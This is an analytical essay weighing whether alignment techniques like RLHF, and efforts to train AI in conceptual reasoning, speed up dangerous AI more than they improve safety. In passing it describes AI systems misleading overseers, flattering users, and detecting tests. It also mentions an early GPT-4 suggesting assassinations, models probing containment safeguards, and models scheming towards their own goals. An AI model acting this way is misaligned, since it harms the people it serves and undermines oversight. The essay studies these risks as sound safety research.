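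Gains do not compound under hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, though one participant in the discussion wondered whether they might. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square of capabilities, and capabilities would approach infinity at 120 months, raising them by 10 per cent at the start brings that moment forward by 10.9 months. That is how long the field would have needed to make the first 10 per cent of progress by itself.

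An early gain can still save more time than a later gain of the same size, because the field advances more slowly early on. If capabilities double every year, the field takes 1.65 months to go from 100 to 110 but about five days to go from 1,000 to 1,010. T already includes this difference, so a researcher who adds an extra amount for compounding counts it twice.

In reply to Shah, Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion. If investment grows by 20 per cent a year, that money becomes about $12 billion in ten years. Shah asked why the example used dollars when the essay's graph had shown capabilities. His argument also applies to dollars. If total investment was $100 billion before the discovery, the extra $2 billion puts it about 40 days ahead of schedule. Ten years later, investment is about $12 billion higher than it would have been, but still about 40 days ahead.

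The formula for time saved also holds when progress isn't steady. As long as the technique multiplies the pace by 1 + r at every level of capabilities, the formula gives the same answer whether growth is exponential, hyperbolic or neither.

### When a head start shrinks or grows

The argument fails when the pace of progress depends on something other than the current level of capabilities. For example, companies take years to build chip factories, and students take years to become researchers, even after an impressive new model comes out.

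Suppose the field makes one unit of progress a month today but will make four a month when it nears a dangerous level, because it will have more chips. A discovery worth one unit puts the field a month ahead today. Near the dangerous level, one unit will take only about a week, so the discovery brings the danger forward by about a week. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the end point forward by about half a year. Investment, chips and training would speed up in response, but not by a full year.

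Some evidence counts against such a large discount. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, described unpublished work on whether progress slows down after a big advance. If technology follows a trend that depends mainly on the passage of time, progress should slow after a big jump until the trend catches up. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to affect the later rate of progress. The data were few and probably incomplete, and the group hadn't analysed them rigorously, so they justify only some caution about Christiano's figure of a half.

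A head start can also grow if a product leads investors to spend more every year from then on, because capabilities then keep rising faster than they otherwise would have. Suppose a milestone is ten years away and a product permanently speeds up progress by 2 per cent. The milestone arrives about ten weeks sooner, whereas the same speed-up for one year would bring it forward by only one week. Ten weeks is within Habryka's range, so even a small speed-up could produce the effect he estimates if it lasts long enough.

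We can't infer how long ChatGPT's effect lasted from the size of the boom that followed. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that AI investment made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom 15 weeks later, ChatGPT is responsible for at most 15 weeks of it, however large the boom became. Christiano made this point when he asked Habryka to think about how many dollars had moved, and how far forward in time. ChatGPT would have a lasting effect only if a later start would have made the boom smaller or slower.

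That could happen if the product changes who takes part, which was Habryka's main worry. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and thought regulation would be much harder once both companies had committed to AI. A later and less spectacular product might not have started a race between them.

Another participant thought the new competitors might slow AI progress. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals can't, so Microsoft and Google might support regulation that protects their position. A sudden run of disruptive AI products could also make the public more willing to accept limits. A researcher can't confidently include these possibilities in the formula, but can list them beside the result, with a guess about how likely each one is and whether it would add or subtract weeks.

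## Weighing faster progress against the safety gained

Even with a good estimate of how much sooner a technique will bring dangerous AI, a researcher still has to judge whether the safety gained is worth it. A week sooner is a lot to accept for a slightly politer chatbot, but little for a reliable way to catch deceptive models. Alignment researchers disagree about how to weigh the two effects, and their rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technique.

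### Safety gained per unit of acceleration

Most practical alignment techniques shorten timelines a little and improve the odds of a good outcome a little. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* therefore argues for asking how much safety each technique brings relative to the acceleration it causes, instead of sorting techniques into alignment and capabilities. RLHF does badly by this standard because it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

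The natural standard for judging the ratio is the average for the whole field. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 100 more units of capabilities progress, and the field makes 0.2 units of safety progress for each of them. It will then have 20 units of safety when the danger arrives. A technique that adds 3 units of safety and 5 of capabilities leaves 95 units for the rest of the field, which makes 19 units of safety progress along the way. The total is 22, so the technique helps. If it had added 1 unit of safety and 10 of capabilities, the total would have been 19, and the technique would have done harm. In general:

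safety when the danger arrives = s + a × (K − c)

Here s and c are the safety and capabilities that the technique adds, K is the capabilities progress left before the danger, and a is the field's average ratio of safety to capabilities progress. The technique raises the total only if s/c is greater than a.

But the ratio can't rank techniques. A technique that adds 1 unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinite ratio but raises the total only to 21, while one that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities raises it to 29.8. Christiano makes this point and prefers to subtract the harm of acceleration from the safety gained, which in this example is s − a × c.

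*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives governments and charitable foundations a further reason to care about the ratio of safety gained to capabilities progress. Companies already want to pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful, so outside funding for it may only replace theirs. However, a funder with a large budget will run out of projects with very good ratios and have to fund worse ones.

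Beating the field's average may also be too easy, because far more money goes into capabilities than into safety, which keeps the average low. If making AI safe takes 50 units of safety work, a technique that raises the total from 20 to 22 doesn't prevent a disaster unless many other contributions supply the rest. The calculation also assumes that one unit of safety work is as good as another.

### Work that has to be done in order

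Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often hears researchers say that their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because some kinds of alignment research can't be sped up by adding people.

In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. Within a chain, each year's work depends on the year before, so the chain takes at least 25 years however many people work on it.

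If AI becomes dangerous in 26 years and work on the chains starts today, they will be finished with one year to spare. A technique that immediately completed all 900 person-years of divisible work but made AI dangerous two years sooner would leave each chain a year short. Researchers would have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years and still be unable to align the AI. The technique would have provided 450 person-years of safety work for each year of time lost, which is a very high ratio, but it would have caused the failure. Without it, 180 people could have done the same divisible work during any five of the 26 years.

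Losing two years changes the outcome only if the deadline is close to the time the chains take. With 40 years left, the chains would be finished despite the loss, and with 20 left they would be unfinished anyway. Nobody knows the deadline, but if the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, losing two years lowers the chance of finishing the chains from 62.5 to 57.5 per cent.

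Soares has theoretical work in mind when he talks about chains. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at something like general relativity without years of solitary thought, and he thinks a field sometimes needs a new generation, raised on half-right concepts, to find better ones. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people. He is therefore less worried about agent foundations, even though it might also advance capabilities. The prospect of thousands of researchers joining once AI is visibly dangerous doesn't reassure him either. They would add many person-years, but he expects only a handful of calendar years to be left by then.

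In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano objected that Soares had given no real evidence that alignment requires long sequences of steps while capabilities work can be done in parallel. This is the model's weak point, because building dangerous AI may also involve steps that have to happen in order. If so, a technique that speeds up only the parallel work would hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

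The 25-year chains also look out of date. If AI fully automates AI research within several months to several years, as Christiano now thinks possible, human researchers can't finish such a chain whatever anyone does about RLHF. The argument still applies to problems that take one good team two or three years, and would apply to longer ones if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it.

### Whether safety researchers are too few to matter

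Soares's argument also requires safety work to bring the deadline noticeably closer, and Christiano doubts that it does. If 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety and gave no thought to capabilities, he expects they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. He thinks even an extra 10 per cent of people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only 3 per cent, partly because progress also depends on computing power.

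He compared this cost with the benefit of safety work in the same discussion:

cost of acceleration / value of safety work = A × B × C

A is again the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety (1 to 10 per cent), and B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly (10 per cent). C, the new term, is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He chose 10 for C because losing a month also leaves less time for everything else people do to prepare for advanced AI. The harm then comes to between 1 and 10 per cent of the value of the safety work.

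Christiano's own estimate was closer to 1 per cent, since he thinks research accounts for less than 30 per cent of what shortens timelines, with the rest coming from better chips, experience with products and newly trained people. He also warned that avoiding capabilities holds back safety research. If safety researchers abandoned 30 per cent of their possible topics, he expects the damage would be at least two to four times worse than a 30 per cent cut in output across all topics, because people would crowd into the remaining ones.

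The main dispute is over B, which other safety researchers seem to put ten to a hundred times higher. At the top of that range, the harm from faster progress is at least as large as the safety benefit, even if safety researchers are only 1 per cent of the field. But B can't be that high for a large group. If a tenth of all AI researchers were each ten times as good at advancing capabilities as people who are trying to advance them, that tenth would produce as much progress as the entire field.

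It could easily be right for one project. If 99 safety projects do nothing for capabilities and the hundredth does ten times as much as an ordinary capabilities project, the average safety project still does only 10 per cent as much as an ordinary capabilities project.

Geoffrey Irving led work on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind and later joined a government institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, Irving writes that the arguments for safety work in AI companies are correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

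### What a lost week costs

For a single technique, it is easier to work in person-years than in shares of a field. Suppose a technique brings dangerous AI seven days closer, 1,000 people are working on safety, and each day of their work is equally valuable. They lose 7,000 days of work, or about 19 person-years, so the technique must add more than that to benefit safety overall. Making 100 safety researchers 10 per cent more productive for two years would barely be enough, since it would add 20 person-years.

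The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption, and the answer changes a good deal with the others:

| Assumptions | Person-years to repay |
|---|---|
| Seven days, 1,000 researchers | 19 |
| Three weeks, 1,000 researchers | 58 |
| Seven days, 5,000 researchers by the time the danger arrives | 96 |
| Seven days, 1,000 researchers, with work in the lost week ten times as valuable as work today | 192 |

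The total would also be about 192 if, as Christiano assumes, a lost week does ten times as much harm as the loss of safety research alone. A full account would subtract the value of whatever else the team could have done with its time. Soares would object that 20 person-years of work that can be split among people can't make up for losing the last week needed to finish work that must be done in order.

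The last row raises the harder question of whether the lost week really comes from the end of the timeline. Christiano thinks early acceleration mostly takes away time now, when it is less valuable. We return to this question after describing the benefits he expected from RLHF.

### What RLHF was meant to give back

Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. He thought it would run into trouble where people can't tell good outcomes from bad ones, or where a model behaves well until it can do irreversible harm. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would work on those problems.

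He argues that it is hard to interest anyone in a speculative flaw of RLHF when nobody has built RLHF and models still misbehave in cruder ways. Theory can show that a failure is plausible, but he thinks researchers learn more from building a working system. He also thinks the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously. In his view, much early alignment research solved problems that arise only if learning from human feedback takes impractically many examples. Building RLHF showed that it doesn't, so researchers knew which of that work they could drop.

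RLHF also shares components with more ambitious proposals. In debate, for example, a model learns from the verdicts of an expensive human judge, much as it does in RLHF. Engineers who got RLHF working therefore gained skills that debate would need. Christiano contrasts this with a safety community that avoids anything useful to products and then has to implement its ideas with no engineering experience.

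Some critics say RLHF hides problems, because it trains models not to do things that look bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or train them under weak supervision and check the results with stronger supervision. The weakly supervised models can also provide realistic examples of AI misleading its overseers, which are otherwise hard to get.

The follow-up work is the weakest part of Christiano's case, because a head start helps safety research little while nobody can build on it. He concedes that most of this work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He calls this the most convincing argument that RLHF research had little impact, since researchers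 could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods suited to small models.

Ngo is harsher. In *What just happened?*, he writes that, to a first approximation, the next step RLHF was supposed to lead to never came. He says Anthropic handed more and more of the checking of AI behaviour to AI systems instead of developing principled ways for people to do it. If he is right, the remaining benefit is mostly engineering experience and a better understanding of how RLHF fails. These gains are real but smaller than the ones Christiano hoped for in 2017.

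### Using up the overhang

Christiano also defends RLHF by arguing that it used up an overhang, so capabilities jumped while systems were still weak instead of later. He thinks this argument is especially strong for methods like RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, because developers can add them quickly once they want them.

His guess in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, that a year's advance now brings the end point only half a year closer, shows how the trade works. People lose a year at the present level of AI and get half a year back later, when systems are closer to dangerous. Let w be the value of a later year compared with a present one. The net gain, in present years, is then:

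0.5 × w − 1

At w = 2 the two effects cancel, which is the case Christiano describes. At w = 1, people lose the equivalent of half a year, and at w = 5 they gain the equivalent of a year and a half. He thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe would be, though he allowed that the average might be less extreme.

Christiano thought the world would probably have been better off if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010, but that acceleration changed from helpful to harmful around the time GPT-3 did appear. Conjecture, which wrote the essay he was answering, put the change at GPT-2. They therefore differed by only about a year, and both put the change before ChatGPT.

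Conjecture and Rohin Shah then disagreed about whether reducing an overhang can justify faster progress. Conjecture argued that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities, since both make AI more capable sooner. It also argued that nobody can predict which abilities are safe in which model. It compared each advance to rolling a die that is more heavily loaded towards catastrophe each time. Shah replied that everyone in the debate already accepted that faster progress leaves less time. He said the smaller overhang was a benefit to weigh against that loss, and that Conjecture hadn't shown that this benefit was illusory.

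Shah is right about the logic, but the burden of proof probably lies with people who want to accelerate. The direct effect of speeding up AI is to leave less time, while slower progress afterwards is a side effect. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* therefore recommends assuming that the direct effect is larger until someone examines the particular case.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues against assuming that some other limit will hold AI progress back later. He says safety researchers made this assumption each time they used overhangs to justify faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI can do. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on. Chips were the best remaining candidate, but investors are now investing heavily in those too.

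Some of the same people now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If so, a shortage of chips wouldn't slow it down, and the work they defended as using up spare hardware would have brought that rapid improvement closer. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he objects that the idea is inconsistent with their earlier defense.

### When closing an overhang helps

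Slow progress now doesn't always lead to a jump later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that limits the computing power used for training, and concludes that rapid progress would follow only if the limit disappeared suddenly and developers could catch up to where they would otherwise have been.

Evidence about hardware gives some support to both sides. A participant in the discussion of the overhang post imagined a three-year pause in which chipmakers released three new generations, each four times better than the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing as before the pause. But developers would still have to build data centres for the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned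 Hyperion data centre. Delays like these would make the increase in computing more gradual.

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up quickly after a stall, a pattern known as an overhang. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for cases and concluded that there weren't any. Readers suggested warships between the two world wars as a counterexample. Data on naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 seem to show an overhang for the US navy, and maybe for Italy's, but not for the other great powers.

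RLHF needs little extra computing power, though, so a developer with a large base model could add it quickly, whereas warships and data centres take years to build. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for RLHF, which fits the two conditions better than hardware does.

Even so, a jump that is likely to happen may not be worth bringing forward. One participant in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* proposed that closing an overhang is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early has no further effect on capabilities. It must not attract investment, give people extra time to build on the new ability, or remove the last obstacle to dangerous AI. The participant later called these conditions too strict, and said instead that the lost time usually matters more than the benefit of closing the overhang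 early.

RLHF probably meets the first condition, since few people think it would never have been discovered otherwise. It doesn't meet the condition about investment, because it helped produce ChatGPT, which attracted money and new competitors. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of the harm RLHF did, but not to zero. The argument would be stronger for an improvement that only a few safety researchers could see, such as privately finding out what a model can do before its developer trains a larger one.

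### Techniques that make models both safer and better

Supporters of techniques with a negative alignment tax, meaning those that also improve performance, expect competition to keep developers building more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. They favor these techniques because even careless developers will adopt them for the performance.

An invented example shows how much adoption can matter. Five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 41 per cent. A costly technique halves a developer's risk, but only the two most careful developers use it, and the overall chance falls to 34 per cent. If the technique also improved performance and all five used it, the chance would fall to 23 per cent. The extra capability might raise the risk again, but each developer's risk would have to rise from 5 to about 8 per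 cent before universal adoption was no safer than adoption by the two careful developers alone.

Developers can often take the capability and leave the safety behind, though the example assumes they can't. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. Between the rounds, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it shows that most of the commercial value can come from a stage that makes a model more dangerous if misused. The negative tax applied to RLHF with both rounds combined, and a less careful developer could stop after the first.

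The claim that a technique has a negative alignment tax is more convincing when the same change improves both safety and performance. If a model stops inventing references, no developer will want to reverse the change. But even then, the tax is negative only for today's models. A safe version of a much more powerful system may still be no easier to build than a dangerous one, which is the comparison that matters to people who fear an AI takeover.

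### When safety work raises the risk

Techniques with a positive alignment tax have a different problem, which people have stressed more in 2026. Without regulation, safety techniques are optional, so careful developers adopt them and slow down while reckless ones carry on. If a careful developer is two months ahead and new safety checks slow it by 10 per cent, a reckless rival that skips them catches up after 20 months and then has the most advanced AI. Good safety research could therefore put a more reckless developer in the lead.

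The argument's weakest step is assuming that safety slows a company down for long. Safety checks take computing power and staff, and failing one can mean retraining a model. But trustworthy models also win customers, and a disaster could ruin a reckless company. A researcher can estimate the slowdown. If the technique adds a day to a six-month project, rivals gain almost nothing. The argument fails altogether if regulators require everyone to run the same checks. It also fails for techniques with a negative tax, meaning they make models more capable as well as safer, because a reckless developer would use them too, although that developer would also gain the extra capability.

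Safety work can also lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". A company that bears only part of the harm from an accident will accept more risk than society should.

Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth another $1 billion to customers. An accident would cost society $50 billion, of which the developer would have to pay $5 billion. The developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 4 per cent. At 30 per cent, the developer doesn't release the system, so it harms nobody. If an alignment technique lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the developer releases the system, with an expected harm of $5 billion against $2 billion in benefits. A better technique that lowers the chance to 1 per cent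 reduces the expected harm to $0.5 billion, so society benefits from the release.

A partial fix can therefore be worse than none, even if it doesn't speed up AI research. A ratio of safety to acceleration would not capture this harm, because the system is safer than before. Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable. They recommend licensing rules that would let regulators block a release if it carried more risk than society is willing to accept.

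## Judging work that makes AI better at alignment research

Some researchers want to train AI systems to do alignment research, or to reason better about the philosophy and strategy behind it. The benefit might be large, because AI could eventually do far more safety work than everyone now in the field. But this work aims to make AI more capable, whereas RLHF did so as a side effect. Supporters therefore have to argue that the added capability will help safety more than it helps people building more powerful AI.

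### What people are working on

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which is about using language models for scalable oversight. The zine Fred Talks (2026) included it in its 15 April issue. OpenAI also plans to use AI for alignment.

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has the narrower aim of making models better at conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions where people can't check the answer and have to rely on argument. One such question is whether a plan for supervising superhuman AI would work. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain that AI training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at questions that have neither. They cite a report by the evaluator METR, which found that agents had much worse judgement than human experts but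 were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify.

Many questions in safety research are of the harder kind. Cooper points out that much of this research concerns AI more capable than any human, which has no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some things right the first time.

Caspar Oesterheld works on this at Redwood and mentors at MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers. His MATS profile, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, concedes that many of the relevant skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also cause AI risk, and that companies already work on them. He wants to improve skills that ordinary training neglects or even damages, for instance when it teaches models to flatter. Most of the work is building datasets and testing whether training methods raise scores.

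The team measures those scores with three benchmarks, which it built with Anthropic and combines into one index.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Size | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position, as an expert would | 1,461 arguments about 560 positions | 60 per cent |
| ACCoRD | Give consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 hand-checked constraints | 20 per cent |
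| DTBench | Reason about decisions that involve predictions of its own behaviour, or near copies of itself | 407 multiple-choice questions | 20 per cent |

A model fails an ACCoRD constraint if, for example, it assigns a 30 per cent chance to some AI being conscious but a 40 per cent chance to some AI being conscious and able to suffer, because the second can't be more likely than the first.

A score of 0 on the index means random guessing. Experts' ratings are noisy, so the team expects even an ideal model to score about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two benchmarks, the highest realistic total is 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

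Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a model's high score partly reflects agreement with one researcher. The team checked this by having four to six people separately rate about 50 of the arguments and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Where several people rated an argument, they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them.

### Why supporters think it favours safety

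In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider how people might hand safety research over to AI. They argue that the AI would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and messy conceptual questions. They also think the handover is safer with a less capable model, so they suggest speeding up the development of skills that alignment research needs while advancing general capabilities as little as possible.

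Suppose models don't become good enough at conceptual work until 2029, by which time they can also break into almost any computer network. If special training gave a 2027 model the same skill at conceptual work, people could hand the work to a system that would do less damage if it turned out to be untrustworthy. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that the training might also speed up AI in general.

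Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, hopes instead that AI with a better grasp of strategy would help bring about a pause in AI development, as described in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai explains why a pause may have to be long. Treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, and resisting AI manipulation may require a theory of how philosophical reasoning works, which could take decades to develop. Dai's plan needs AI that is already aligned, and Dai warns that strategic competence could make things worse.

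Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

The May 2026 post *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* makes the case for mathematics instead. It forecasts near-superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027 and argues that almost nobody is building the tools to turn $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. If that is right, a small group could direct a very large amount of mathematical work.

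One commenter asked which theory would help safety more than capabilities. A possible answer in the comments was that theory has hardly affected deep learning in twenty years, except for muP, a mathematically derived way to choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. If theory rarely helps developers, producing more of it should do little for capabilities. Another commenter replied that many theoretical results are just not useful for capabilities yet. The twenty-year record also reflects the speed at which humans work, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when AI produces theory in bulk.

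The blog post *Define measure and improve reasoning qualities whose advancements selectively favor safe over unsafe superintelligence* describes efforts at Redwood and similar proposals from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought. Its author also wants better reasoning but found no explanation of why it would help safety in particular, given that a misaligned AI could use the same reasoning to take control.

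### The same obstacles hold back both kinds of research

A fuller criticism appeared on LessWrong in 2026. Its writer, called the critic here, argues that AI systems are bad at alignment research for much the same reasons they are bad at AI research in general. The systems form poor beliefs, handle messy concepts badly, and become unreliable when nobody can tell them the right answer. Anyone who fixes these faults for alignment research probably also fixes them for companies that want to automate AI development.

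The critic doubts that a narrower target would help much. To get better at messy reasoning about philosophy, a model may have to get better at messy reasoning in general. Even if the new skill stayed within philosophy, a company could see that the method behind it worked and apply that method to designing neural networks. The prompt "Let's think step by step" helped lead to reasoning models, though it had also looked like a harmless way to get better answers from a model.

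Faster progress would also leave less time for projects that AI can't speed up as much. The critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique, and developing ways to verify how much computing power countries use. A commenter objected that better AI researchers would make up for the lost time by doing extra safety work. The critic agreed that they would make up for some of it, but thought people trying to get a bill through Congress would gain little from having an AI six months ahead of today's, while the companies would gain a great deal.

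The criticism also concerns trust, because people who hand over alignment research need an AI that is both good at it and honest about it. The critic expects models to gain the skill anyway as they improve, but developers still can't reliably stop models from flattering users or departing from the character they were trained to have. If the critic is right, working directly on alignment would make a safe handover possible sooner than working on skill would, even if the extra skill had no side effects.

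The critic, who is not certain that the work does net harm, argues that the work is unnecessarily risky because other projects look equally promising. One is to stop models from noticing when someone is testing them, which would make safety tests more reliable and seems to have little commercial value.

### A supporter's reply

A researcher who had worked on a decision-theory dataset for language models defended this kind of work against the criticism. They agreed that new training techniques tend to spread from one subject to another, but said that most of the useful work doesn't need them. People could record philosophers' discussions and train on the transcripts, build better tests, or write the instructions an AI grader needs to mark philosophical arguments. A company that wants better chip designs would learn little from any of these.

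The supporter also thinks creativity in AI research comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers can have a model attempt such a problem a billion times and reward the one attempt with a clever new idea. They can't do that for philosophy, because nobody can pick out the one good idea from a billion attempts, and a grader would probably reward confident nonsense. So a developer who wanted a more inventive AI researcher would train it on mathematics and engineering, not ethics. Work on what is right or rational may be especially separate from AI capabilities, because answering those questions well need not improve any prediction about the world.

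The critic had argued that people like the supporter seem to hold three beliefs that can't all be true: that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning, that conceptual reasoning overlaps with general capabilities, and that outsiders can hardly improve general capabilities because companies have already found all the easy improvements.

The supporter replied with the example of Ainu, a language from northern Japan with very few speakers. Someone who knew Ainu could make models much better at debating ethics in it, but might be unable to make them any better at debating ethics in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily. The three beliefs are therefore consistent as long as the neglected task needs something extra that companies haven't supplied.

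For philosophy, the extra part may simply be using skills the model already has. The supporter recalled older Claude models making statements such as "0>1" when reasoning about decision theory, a mistake the supporter didn't remember them making elsewhere. A few examples might be enough to get such a model to apply its ordinary arithmetic to philosophy, without teaching it any new arithmetic.

The example answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle whether conceptual reasoning is like Ainu. If models lack only something specific to philosophy, training them on it is fairly safe. If they lack a general ability to weigh arguments that nobody can check, the critic is right to expect that teaching them this ability would help with many other tasks. The critic mentions designing an AI that keeps learning after its training ends, which may require that ability.

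On trust, the supporter replied that models are already aligned enough for ordinary improvements to help. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1 was. This is a good answer for experiments, since people can rerun them. It is weaker for conceptual work, where the research is being done because there is no way to check the work. People now distrust AI philosophy because it is visibly poor, and a model that only seemed to have improved would be more likely to mislead them.

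### What the measurements show about transfer

Both sides rely on claims about transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The critic cites experiments in which training on logic problems improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The supporter reports that AI developers usually find the opposite at small scales, and often reject proposed philosophy datasets as too distant from what their customers do. The supporter accepts some exceptions, including instruction tuning, where the FLAN and T0 results showed transfer.

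These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Logic and mathematics both rely on careful deduction, and instruction tuning teaches a habit that nearly every task uses. Neither is much evidence about whether learning to judge an argument about consciousness makes a model better at choosing an AI experiment.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides some evidence of transfer in the other direction. Cooper and colleagues plotted the score of each laboratory's most capable model at the time of its release and found that scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Ordinary training therefore seems to improve conceptual reasoning considerably. But a company's most capable model isn't always its best at conceptual reasoning. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks, yet each scored lower on the index than another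 model from the same company. The comparison is slightly less exact for Fable 5, because the team used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to reply.

If ordinary training can make conceptual reasoning worse, that would be a stronger reason to work on it separately. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* raises the possibility that training on mathematics and code destroys philosophical ability. A company could test this with little compute by running the three benchmarks on saved copies of a model from before, during and after that training.

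METR found that agents had much worse judgement than human experts. This fits the critic's view, since poor judgement could hold back both AI research and alignment research. But the finding doesn't show that training a model in conceptual reasoning would improve its judgement about AI experiments.

The critic's view would look weaker, at least for research that an experiment can settle within days, if models came to choose experiments better than experts do while still scoring well below the index's ceiling. Inventing a new kind of network might still depend on the slow, vague thinking that comes before anyone knows what to measure.

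### How much sooner, and at what cost

The rising scores also limit how much difference the work can make. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August 2026 that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year. If the trend continues, a technique that raised a model's score to the ceiling today would be less than a year ahead of ordinary progress on that benchmark. By the formula for time saved, it could bring dangerous AI forward by only a fraction of that year. The benefit is limited too, because safety researchers would have the better model to themselves for less than a year.

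The limit is looser if LMCA misses part of the skill. A model can learn to rate other people's arguments as Cooper does but be unable to come up with a good one. The team can already have one model write new arguments and another rate them, but it doesn't yet count the results in the index.

The supporter's main argument is about opportunity cost, the value of what a researcher gives up by choosing one project over another. In a separate post, *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, the supporter argues that nearly every alignment project has some bad side effect, so pointing one out is not enough to reject the project. The supporter also thinks the side effects of conceptual-reasoning work are small compared with its benefits.

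A hypothetical choice between two projects illustrates the argument. The first, training a model in conceptual reasoning, would add 20 person-years of safety work but bring dangerous AI one day closer. With 1,000 people working on safety, losing a day removes about 2.7 person-years, so the net gain is 17.3. The second project would add 10 person-years and have no side effects. A team that chose the second out of caution would give up 7.3 person-years. The first project would have to bring dangerous AI almost four days closer before the second became the better choice.

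The critic can use the same calculation. If making tests harder for models to detect would add 18 person-years with no side effects, it beats the first project, even though that project's side effects are small. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much the projects would achieve. The critic thinks direct work on alignment would achieve at least as much as work that makes AI better at alignment research. The supporter replies that anyone can name an alternative that lacks a particular risk, and that the alternative will have its own difficulties.

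Opportunity cost also counts against some attempts to automate alignment research. Much of that research is writing code, running experiments and analysing results, which AI developers also do. The supporter advises against trying to make AI better at these tasks, mostly because companies already work so hard on this that an outsider would probably add nothing.

### Abilities that nobody else is training

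If outsiders have little effect on skills that companies already train, they have the most effect on skills that companies neglect, and some of those skills are dangerous. The supporter worries about this much more than about faster AI progress. For instance, researchers could make models much better at finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain them. No company is trying to sell that ability, so hardly anyone else would have developed it.

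In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the pseudonymous writer williawa (2026) mainly objects that better conceptual reasoning could make models dangerous earlier, leaving people less time to use them safely on narrower tasks. Williawa argues that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, or secretly working towards their own goals. A model may have slightly wrong aims in many separate situations without working out what they add up to or how to achieve them. Better conceptual reasoning could help it do both.

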